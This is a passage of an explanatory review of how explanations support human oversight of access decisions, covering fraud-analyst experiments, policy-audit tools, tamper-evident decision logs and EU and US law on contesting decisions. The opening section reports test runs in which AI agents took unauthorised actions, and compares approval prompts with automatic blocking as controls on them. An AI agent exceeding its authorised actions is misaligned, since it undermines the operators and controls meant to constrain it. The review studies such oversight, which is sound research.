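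Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than most reviewers would see. If only 10 in every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved requests at the rates in the table, they would stop four or five unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and refuse about 83 legitimate ones. With the linked view, they would stop seven or eight and refuse about 140. The linked view would lower total accuracy from 91% to 86%, even though people would catch more of the unsafe requests. In practice, the approval rates would probably change as reviewers stopped expecting unsafe requests.

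The linked view did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed for these cases and suggest showing the derivation step by step.

The volunteers read only correct statements, but a deployed system would sometimes produce incorrect ones. In a separate test, the software that traces where a file came from caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Nobody yet knows how reviewers would respond to a confident statement that left out the raw invoice rows.

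The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked every action it flagged or could not classify, the number of test runs in which an agent did something unauthorised fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. Blocking prevented much more legitimate work when part of the event record was missing, and the agent then completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks. For violations that software can detect reliably, automatic blocking looks like a better safeguard than an approval prompt, and people's attention is more useful for the actions the software cannot classify.

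### Auditing cloud policies

An administrator who reads a policy has to work out everything it allows, not only the outcome of one request. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool called PolicySummarizer to do this. It takes a cloud policy and describes the resources that the policy opens up:

1. It translates the policy into logical constraints and builds an automaton, a simple abstract machine that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows.
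2. From the automaton it extracts a regular expression, a pattern that matches the name of every allowed resource.
3. A language model rewrites this pattern in a shorter form.
4. The tool compares the two patterns. If they differ by more than a limit the user has set, it discards the model's version and shows the exact one.

In one example, a musician wants to let the public open the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another. The exact pattern is more than 4,000 characters long, while the model's version matches the same names and fits on one line.

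Vatsa and colleagues gave the language model this narrow job because models did badly when asked about policies directly. Reasoning models available in 2025 correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a request only 59% to 68% of the time. Half of the test requests were denials, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

For the comparison, let E be the set of names that the exact pattern matches and S the set that the simplified one matches, up to a maximum length. The similarity is

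**J = |E ∩ S| / |E ∪ S|**

A score of 1 means that the two sets are identical, and Vatsa and colleagues advise users to demand exactly 1 in high-assurance reviews. A summary can score just below 1 and still contain a serious mistake. Suppose a policy allows access to everything in a public folder and also to one payroll file. A summary that left out the payroll file would miss one name among an enormous number of possible names, so its score would be almost perfect.

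They tested the tool on 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers with moderate experience of AWS. In one task, participants listed everything a policy exposed. The policy had several restrictive statements that distracted from a single broad one that opened every storage bucket. In the other task, participants compared two policies and listed what the newer one had opened or closed. The policies looked different but allowed exactly the same requests, so the right answer was "nothing" both times. Participants did each task first with the raw policy text and then with the tool.

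| What participants had to identify | Correct with raw text | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the policy exposed | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| One exposed path outside the intended bucket | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| Access added by the new policy | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| Access removed by the new policy | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

Most of the gains are large, but everyone used the tool second, after studying the policies as raw text, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Vatsa and colleagues tried to estimate how much, using the only task without a statistically significant gain, which was finding one exposed path. Twelve people failed it with the raw text and six failed it with the tool. If practice caused all of that improvement and helped equally with the other tasks, between 28 and 33 people would have got each of those right the second time. The actual figures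 were 38 to 41. The assumption that practice helps equally is a guess, but it would have to be badly wrong for practice alone to explain the gains.

The design of the tasks is a bigger concern. The tool prints more or less what the participants had to list, so their high scores partly show that people can copy a correct answer. Participants never saw an incorrect summary, and the comparison task never included a real change. Someone could get full marks on that task by reading "no difference" and believing it, but the result doesn't show whether the same person would notice one dangerous new permission in a long list of harmless ones.

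When shown the raw text, more than half of the participants wrongly identified changes between two policies that did the same thing. An approver who reads the text of a proposed policy change, as many organisations require, may therefore have little idea of its effect.

### When the rule for settling conflicts gets in the way

People who edit policies also need to know how the engine combines rules. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) examined this in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, using a simulated Windows file system. When one rule denied a group access to a file and another allowed a member of that group to open it, Windows applied the denial. The researchers proposed applying the more specific rule instead, so that a rule about one person would override a rule about a group. The system would default to denial only when neither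 rule was more specific.

The participants were 54 students in technical subjects, none of whom had worked as a system administrator. They played a teaching assistant looking after a music department's files. Two groups of 18 used the same grid interface, which coloured each person's actual access to each file green or red. Access followed the Windows rule in one group and the specificity rule in the other. A third group used the ordinary Windows screens.

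The grid users completed 70.4% of the tasks correctly under the specificity rule and 41.7% under the Windows rule. The group with the ordinary Windows screens completed 33.3% correctly. Changing how the software settled conflicts therefore improved accuracy much more than replacing the screens did.

Most of what went wrong can be explained by one task, in which Jana, another teaching assistant, needs to edit a handout. She belongs to two groups, one that is allowed to open the file and one that is denied. Under the specificity rule, students could click Jana's red square to turn it green, and 89% succeeded. Under the Windows rule, the same click added a rule that allowed Jana to edit the file, but the square stayed red because the group's denial still applied. Students had to change the rule for the whole group or remove Jana from it, and only 11% succeeded.

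The specificity rule did not win every time. In this table, both columns refer to people using the grid.

| Task | Intended result | Correct under specificity rule | Correct under Windows rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | keep his access after he joins a denied group | 56% | 6% |
| Kent | let a group's denial override his own access | 50% | 88% |
| Lance | block him from a folder, though his group may open a file in it | 94% | 39% |
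| Adria | same conflict as Lance, but with access intended | 61% | 83% |
| Jana | give her access despite a group's denial | 89% | 11% |
| Pablo | same conflict as Jana | 72% | 22% |

Kent's case is the worrying one for security because anyone who overlooked his old permissions left him with access he should have lost. Half of the students who used the specificity rule failed this task. A mistake with Jana or Charles locks out someone who should get in, which is annoying but easy to notice because the person will complain. Lance's case favours the specificity rule for the same security reason. The overall averages don't show which rule is safer, because that depends on how often each situation comes up.

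*More than skin deep* (2011), the version presented at a conference, reports significant differences on five of the six tasks and concludes that changes to a system's underlying rules can affect usability in ways that no interface can correct. The experiment does not establish this, because none of the interfaces explained why Jana's square stayed red. The researchers told the students that rules can combine in unexpected ways, but not how. A message such as "the group's denial still blocks Jana" might have helped a lot.

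Operators can make the same mistake in Cedar, where a forbid rule overrides any permit rule. If an operator sees that the finance analyst cannot export and writes a new permit rule for her, the export will still be blocked. An explanation that names the forbid rule is clearly useful here because it shows the operator which rule is responsible. No one has yet measured how many more operators would then make the right change, and some might delete the forbid rule for everyone.

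### Access reviews and emergency access

There is little direct evidence about access reviews. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) began with interviews about this work. Interviewees mentioned the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. The paper concludes that a reviewer needs to know about the person, their job, the access they hold and the history of the policy, and it presents the AuthzMap interface, designed to supply this information.

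A study with 340 participants and seven scenarios then compared AuthzMap with two commercial systems. AuthzMap made the review more efficient in five scenarios. It improved the accuracy of people's actions in one and reduced it in another. Helping people finish sooner is worthwhile, but it doesn't address Francis's complaint about reviewers who approve everything because they have no time. Those reviewers might use the time saved to think harder about each permission, or they might just approve everything sooner.

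No published field trial appears to have measured whether explanations help people overrule wrong decisions about real access. All the access studies above used invented scenarios, which lack some of the pressures on a real approver. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, observe that people who decide on changes to access policies lean towards business or security interests, depending on their perspective and circumstances. Volunteers deciding on an imaginary export do not have to answer to a colleague whose report is late because they denied it, or take the blame for a leak if they allowed it.

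Many hospital patient-record systems have an unusual procedure, known as "breaking the glass", that lets staff overrule a denial and open a blocked record in an emergency. The doctor or nurse typically enters a reason, and the system grants access and records the event so that someone can check it later. The explanation comes from the person who wanted access, and nobody tests it before access is granted because a patient may not be able to wait.

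A nurse could enter "patient care" as the reason for opening almost any record, whether they are treating the patient or are curious about a neighbour. By itself, the entry shows only that someone selected or typed those words. It becomes useful when an investigator can compare it with something the nurse did not write, such as the patient's admission record or the shift rota. If staff on a ward use the emergency override ("break the glass") every day, nobody will be able to check each case properly, and the number of overrides suggests that the ordinary policy refuses access people need for their work. A free-text reason might help the hospital find out which rule to change, but a menu choice of "emergency" will not.

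### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Unlike the access experiments, the fraud review experiments studied professionals working on real cases whose outcomes later became known. The two main experiments date from 2021 and 2022. Both were set at a large online retailer and involved researchers from Feedzai, a Portuguese company. The retailer automatically approved purchases that a model scored as low risk and rejected those it scored as high risk. Human analysts mostly reviewed the uncertain cases in between, where they most needed help but the model's scores were least useful.

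Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional analysts in three stages. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each transaction. In the second, they also saw the model's score. In the third, they also saw a list of the six features that had affected the score most. The researchers computed this list with LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution tool for models built from decision trees.

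A year later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts but changed much of the design. They added two fake explanations as controls. One listed features chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of an internet address. If real explanations helped by accurately describing the model, analysts should perform better with them than with the fakes.

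| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: fraud caught | 2021: time | 2022: accuracy | 2022: fraud caught | 2022: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s |
| With score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s |
| With score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s |
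| With score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s |
| With score and random features | – | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s |
| With score and irrelevant details | – | – | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s |

In the 2021 results, analysts were most accurate with no help from the model. Seeing the model's score made them faster but much less accurate. Adding explanations recovered most of the lost accuracy, but none of the improvements over the score alone was statistically significant.

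The 2022 results were different. The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding a real explanation slowed them down without significantly changing their accuracy or the share of fraud they caught. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones.

### Why the second experiment changed the conclusion

For their 2021 study, Jesus and colleagues deliberately chose a sample in which half of the transactions were fraudulent, although fraud makes up only about 15% of the cases these analysts normally review. People who expect most customers to be honest will approve too many purchases from such a sample, and the analysts caught at most 36% of the fraud. With the score alone, they were right 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the 15% rate in their own study and think the artificial balance may have harmed performance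 in the earlier one.

They also increased the sample to 500 transactions per condition, from 200 without explanations and 300 with each type of explanation, and let the analysts send suspicious cases to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed to the different result.

The researchers assumed that each referral to a senior colleague took ten extra minutes and led to the right answer. Analysts referred 5.9% of cases when they saw only the transaction and 2.2% when they also saw the score. At ten minutes per referral, that drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds by which the score shortened the average case. Most of the reduction in time therefore came from analysts asking for help less often, and its size depends on the ten-minute assumption.

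Restoring the normal fraud rate also exposed a problem with accuracy as a measure. An analyst who approved every transaction without looking would have been right 85% of the time, which beats every row in the table, while catching no fraud whatever. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the money lost to wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the weights they chose, the formula is

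**regret = (0.8 × B + 3 × F) / (4 × L)**

where B is the value of the legitimate purchases that analysts blocked, F is the value of the fraud they let through and L is the value of all the legitimate purchases. The 4 reflects an assumption that a satisfied customer will later spend three times as much again. Blocking an honest $100 purchase costs the retailer $80 on this measure, since the customer may pay another way or come back later, while missing a $100 fraud costs $300.

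Regret was 9.5% with the transaction alone and 8.9% with the score. With explanations it was 9.7% for SHAP, 10.0% for TreeInterpreter and 11.6% for LIME, but none of these differed significantly from the result with the score alone. LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition and also the highest regret. If fraudulent and honest purchases had the same average value, approving everything would have given a regret of about 13%, so the analysts did better on this measure than they would have by approving every purchase.

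The researchers chose these weights after the experiment, partly by asking the analysts, and other retailers would choose different ones. The choice of weights has little effect on the main finding, because explanations did not significantly improve results on the simpler measures either.

Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and about 40% when they also had a real explanation. The drop was not statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent purchases, too few to detect a ten-point drop reliably. The experiment gives no good evidence that explanations help, and it leaves open a real possibility that they make analysts miss more fraud.

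### What the explanations changed

Explanations changed the analysts' confidence and how they rated the available information, but these changes were not reflected in their results. With the score alone, the analysts reported being sure of 24% of their decisions. With real explanations, they reported being sure of 27% to 36% and rated the available information more highly. They could tell that something was wrong with the fake explanations and rated them far lower, even though the transaction data and the score were the same as before.

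Many studies lack even a simple control, let alone one as demanding as fake explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery better with a system's help than without it. The system gave both predictions and explanations, so the predictions alone might account for the improvement. A supplier who reports that reviewers do better with its "explainable" product may also be comparing it with no system at all.

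The fraud experiments also have weaknesses. They used only three analysts, which was all the partner organisation had. The analysts went through the stages in the same order, starting with the transaction alone, so practice may have affected the comparison. They were slowest with SHAP, the first type of explanation they saw. The fake explanations came last, and the researchers suspect that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by then. Nobody told the analysts how they were doing, whereas a manager would at work, so they had no chance to learn when an explanation was worth reading.

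In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same transactions but replaced the analysts with machine-learning models. They trained each model to spot fraud from the transaction, the score and one type of explanation. If an explanation contained useful information that the analysts had overlooked, a model might still find it. No type of explanation gave a significant improvement over having none. The test was fairly weak, because the regret without explanations could plausibly have been anywhere from 4.7% to 12.7%, but its result agrees with those from the analysts.

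That agreement makes sense because an attribution contains no new evidence about the customer. It can help an analyst notice something they would otherwise have missed, but these analysts already knew what to look for, and the list added to their reading.

Interviews with the analysts support this. One stopped reading the explanations when they didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. Another carefully checked each explanation against the data. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against the rest of the transaction, and some indication of how accurate the explanations had been on earlier cases. One asked for all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling. Such a window would be closer to the linked view in the AI agent study than to a longer list of influential features.

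## Explanations as audit records and as a legal duty

An operator reads an explanation while there is still time to change the decision, but an auditor may read it a year later, when the analyst has renewed her training, the department has rewritten its policy and nobody remembers the request. The one-sentence explanation the analyst saw is too short to test, so the auditor needs a record of what the engine received and did.

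### What a decision record has to contain

| Stored item | In the analyst's case | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | who asked, for which file and action, and when | whether the record belongs to this request |
| Attribute values, each with its source and time | training lapsed, according to the training department | whether the facts were true and up to date |
| Policy and engine version | the finance policy in force that day | which rules applied |
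| Model version, instructions and output, if a model took part | none | what the model contributed |
| Outcome and reasons | denied for lapsed training and an unmanaged device | whether a rerun agrees |
| Any override, with its author, time and reason | none | who took responsibility, and on what grounds |

Each attribute value needs two timestamps, one for when the source last changed it and one for when the engine read it. Suppose the analyst finished her course on Monday, the engine denied her request on Tuesday, and the training department entered the course on Thursday with Monday's date. An auditor who looks only at the training records will conclude that the engine misread them. The stored value and its timestamps show that the engine read the records correctly and that the department entered the course three days late.

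An override needs its own entry. If the head of finance approves the export and the system changes "deny" to "allow", the auditor will find an approval that no rule supports. With two entries, the auditor can see the engine's denial, the person who reversed it and the reason that person gave. As with emergency access in hospitals, the auditor still has to compare that reason with other evidence.

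### Replaying a decision, and what prevents it

With a complete record, an auditor can replay the decision:

1. Check that nobody has altered the record.
2. Load the policy version and engine version named in it.
3. Submit the stored request with the stored attribute values, including the original time.
4. Compare the outcome and the matching rules with those in the record.
5. Compare the stored attribute values with the histories that the source systems keep.
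6. Compare the outcome with the finance application's own record of exports.

Software can rerun every decision overnight. Checking the attribute values against their sources takes more work, but a rerun alone doesn't test them.

Replaying a decision fails if the record lacks the attribute values and the source systems keep only current values. Masking personal details in the log has the same effect if the policy tested any of them.

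Replaying old rules in a new engine is also risky. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, translates some of Cedar's example policies into another rule language. Cedar denies requests by default, but the proposal's original design would have approved any request that no forbid rule caught. After Chernov corrected this, the new version agreed with Cedar on 78 of 81 requests in one example. Cedar had allowed the other three under time-based conditions that the new language couldn't express. An auditor who found those three differences might have blamed the original engine for a fault in the translation.

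Learned models' decisions are harder to check with a rerun, because the supplier may have retired the model and a language model's answers can vary. Suppose a model approves a request one time in ten, and the record contains one of those approvals. If an auditor reruns the request 20 times, there is a 12% chance that the model will deny it every time, even though the record is genuine. The organisation has to keep the original output of such models, because the auditor can only use reruns to estimate how often the model gives each answer.

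### Decision artifacts and admission logs

Chernov proposes storing a "decision artifact" for each choice an AI agent's control software makes. The artifact lists the goal, policies, options considered, option chosen and reasons for rejecting the others. In September 2026, Chernov compared this record with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed configuration at a time. The comparison used ten decisions, each with one compliant and one non-compliant option, based on policies from Gatekeeper's library.

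| Auditor's question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | yes | yes |
| Which option served it? | yes | no |
| What else did the system consider? | yes | no |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | yes | yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | yes | no |
| Can an auditor re-derive the decision? | yes | no |

The perfect score is unsurprising because Chernov designed the artifact, wrote the six questions and tested only ten decisions. Three of the questions that couldn't be answered from the log concern a choice between options. Those questions hardly apply to the analyst's export, where the policy engine evaluates a single request.

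Re-deriving the decision worked for all ten artifacts. The procedure took the stored policy result for each option and picked the highest-ranked option that had passed, so if the engine had wrongly recorded a pass, the procedure would have repeated the mistake. It therefore confirms only that each record is internally consistent. Chernov claims that an auditor can verify a decision without the engine, the policies or the original inputs, but an auditor needs all three to check whether the policy results were correct.

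The prototype also stored less than the design calls for. It kept no snapshot of the circumstances at the time, and it recorded the policy version only in the text of rejection messages. If every option passed, the record of a decision might therefore have no policy version.

### What tamper-evident logging adds

Someone with access to an ordinary log can change "lapsed" to "current" after a complaint. Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable by using hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters even one character of a record.

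*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) describes a version for credit decisions. The lender signs a packet containing the inputs, the prediction, the model's identifier, the policy version and the time. Software then hashes each packet, hashes the results in groups of 32, and repeats the grouping until one hash remains, which is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree. The lender signs each root and links it to the previous one. Ten thousand packets need only three levels of grouping, so an auditor who holds the signed root can check one packet without downloading the rest.

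The protection depends on somebody outside the organisation keeping copies of the roots. An organisation that holds the log, the signing key and the only copy of the roots can rebuild the whole tree around a false record. Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that the organisation issuing the packets is honest.

A signed record can still be false, since the log preserves any error in the facts the engine read. The log also can't show a decision that nobody entered, although comparing it with the finance application's list of exports might reveal the omission.

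One of the paper's experiments shows how sound cryptography can protect a misleading account. Each packet commits the lender to a diagram of how facts such as sex, debt and credit score may influence a decision. The lender marks some routes through the diagram as forbidden, and the researchers estimate how often changing an applicant's sex would change the decision through those routes alone. They built discrimination against women into artificial data, and with the correct diagram the estimate was 43.0%. When they left the direct route from sex to the decision out of the diagram, the estimate fell to 1.2%, although the discrimination in the data was the same.

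The lender could have signed either diagram, but committing to one in advance still has some value. The lender can't switch to a more favorable one after a complaint, and an auditor can dispute the one it chose.

### Finding a reason for an access that already happened

Many logs record who opened what but not why. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, tried to supply the reasons for accesses in a hospital system. Hospitals grant broad permissions because locking out a doctor can harm a patient, so the rule that allowed an access explains little about why it happened. Asking staff to enter a reason every time would burden them.

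Fabbri and LeFevre define an explanation as a path through the hospital's database from the patient to the employee. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointments table connects them, and that connection explains why he opened her record. An appointment with somebody else would explain it only if another table connected that person to Dave. Each kind of path is a template, which software can run as a query over the whole log.

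They tested this on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. Simple templates explained 90% of the accesses, but mostly because the same person had opened the same record before. For first accesses, the templates based on appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11%. Appointments usually list the doctor but not the nurses, so the researchers inferred working groups from who tended to open the same records. With these groups added, the templates explained over 94% of all accesses on the seventh day.

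Both additions can excuse misuse. If a nurse looks up a neighbour out of curiosity on Monday, that lookup will count as an "explanation" for another on Tuesday. If staff on one ward routinely read records they have no legitimate reason to read, the software may treat them as a team.

The researchers tested for spurious explanations by mixing the real log with an equal number of random pairs of employees and patients. With broad working groups, more than 90% of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. That share fell to 66% when the researchers added data on laboratory tests, medication and radiology. The test is an easy one, because people who snoop seldom choose patients at random. They look up colleagues, relatives and celebrities, who may well have a genuine connection to the same ward.

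A path in the database shows that a legitimate reason existed, but not that it was the employee's motive. Alice's appointment would explain Dave's access equally well if he had opened the record to find her home address.

An unexplained access isn't proof of misuse either. At the week's average rate, the remaining 6% would be nearly 40,000 accesses a day. Many of the unexplained accesses came from nurses who help several departments with intravenous lines, work that the available data didn't record. The method is best at narrowing down where an investigator should look. A finance department could use it the same way by connecting exports to project assignments or support tickets.

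### Whether a control worked all year

Auditors check separately whether a control, such as the rule that forbids export when training has lapsed, would achieve its purpose if it worked as intended, and whether it worked that way throughout the period.

AS 2201, the internal control standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US public companies, calls these design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. SOC 2 reports, which many software suppliers commission to reassure customers, make the same distinction. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period of months.

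The analyst's denial, however well explained, shows only that the rule worked once. Suppose an administrator switched the rule off for three days in March to clear a backlog. A screenshot of the policy taken in December would show nothing wrong, and an auditor who examined 25 randomly chosen days from that year would miss all three days 81% of the time. A complete history of policy versions would reveal the gap immediately, which is an advantage of automated evidence over sampling.

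AS 2201 allows auditors to rely on earlier tests of a fully automated control if they confirm that it hasn't changed and that the controls over program changes still work. For a policy engine, the list of people who can edit the policy may therefore matter more to an auditor than additional decision records.

Controls that depend on people are harder to verify. AS 2201 requires the auditor to consider whether the person performing the control has the necessary authority and competence. If a manager confirms 400 permissions in ten minutes, the log can be complete, signed and accurate even though the manager barely reviewed them. An explanation stored beside each permission doesn't show that the manager read it, and the experiments on human oversight give little reason to assume that reading it would have helped.

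### The GDPR and the right to contest a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows decisions based solely on automated processing, where they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, only in limited cases. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

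In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what that information must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this explanation did not match the facts.

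The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. That is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, because a convincing description of how credit scores usually work would not satisfy it.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step is not enough. The CJEU suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could suffice. Such an explanation would have to vary both facts for a denial like the analyst's, which had two independent reasons.

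The explanation is meant to let the person challenge the decision, which may require different information from getting a new request approved. To challenge her denial, the analyst needs to know that the engine relied on a lapsed training record. According to the judgment, the right to check whether such data are correct comes from a separate part of Article 15, which gives people access to the data themselves.

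Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case. It rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access when a trade secret was at stake. The case didn't concern confidential security rules, but an employer that refused every explanation on security grounds could expect a similar objection.

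Article 22 does not depend on the use of AI, so an ordinary policy engine can fall under it. A single blocked export would seldom affect anyone significantly enough to qualify, but an automatic suspension that stopped somebody working and earning might. Requiring a person to click to approve the decision may not avoid the article. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU held in an earlier case, SCHUFA, that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it.

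### The AI Act and its later dates

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It doesn't require a stored reason for every decision. The Act's minimum period for keeping these logs is generally six months, which is too short for an audit covering a full year.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system, while staying aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It does not require an explanation for the person affected by a decision.

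Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's recitals add that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC, a consumer organisation, takes the position in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively.

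Article 86 of the EU AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, points out that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. It may therefore be most useful when Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover a decision because a person was involved.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 12 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

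The Omnibus did not change Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before then.

Most workplace access control appears to fall outside these duties. The Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people, which describes an engine like Cedar's. A trained model that grants or denies access is more likely to count as AI, but Annex III doesn't list access control as a high-risk use. It does list systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or performance, or that allocate tasks according to personal traits. A model that cut an employee's access after scoring their behaviour might therefore count as high-risk, while one that predicted which folders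 a new analyst needs probably would not.

### Principal reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit or tell applicants how to obtain those reasons. A lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. It must give its principal reasons, and the official commentary requires them to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered.

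The statement should let applicants find out where they fell short and correct mistakes in the information the lender used. It doesn't have to tell them how to get approved. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short.

The regulation also does not fix the number of reasons a lender must give. The commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help, but also that a lender using a credit-scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If a fact such as a previous bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name it. The commentary does not say what to do when five such facts apply at once.

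For credit scores, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

| | Points for income | Points for length of residence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20 | 10 |
| Average for people who only just passed | 25 | 18 |
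| Average for all applicants | 35 | 20 |

The applicant is 5 points behind on income and 8 behind on residence when compared with people who only just passed, so residence would be listed first. Income would be listed first in a comparison with all applicants, where the gaps are 15 and 10 points. Both statements would be accurate, and they differ only because of the choice of baseline, which affects Shapley values in the same way.

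Regulation B requires a lender that turns down a loan application to give the applicant reasons. It generally doesn't treat a refusal to authorise a single transaction as adverse action, so a shopper whose card payment fails at the till usually has no right to reasons under it. The regulation also doesn't apply to an employee who can't open a file.
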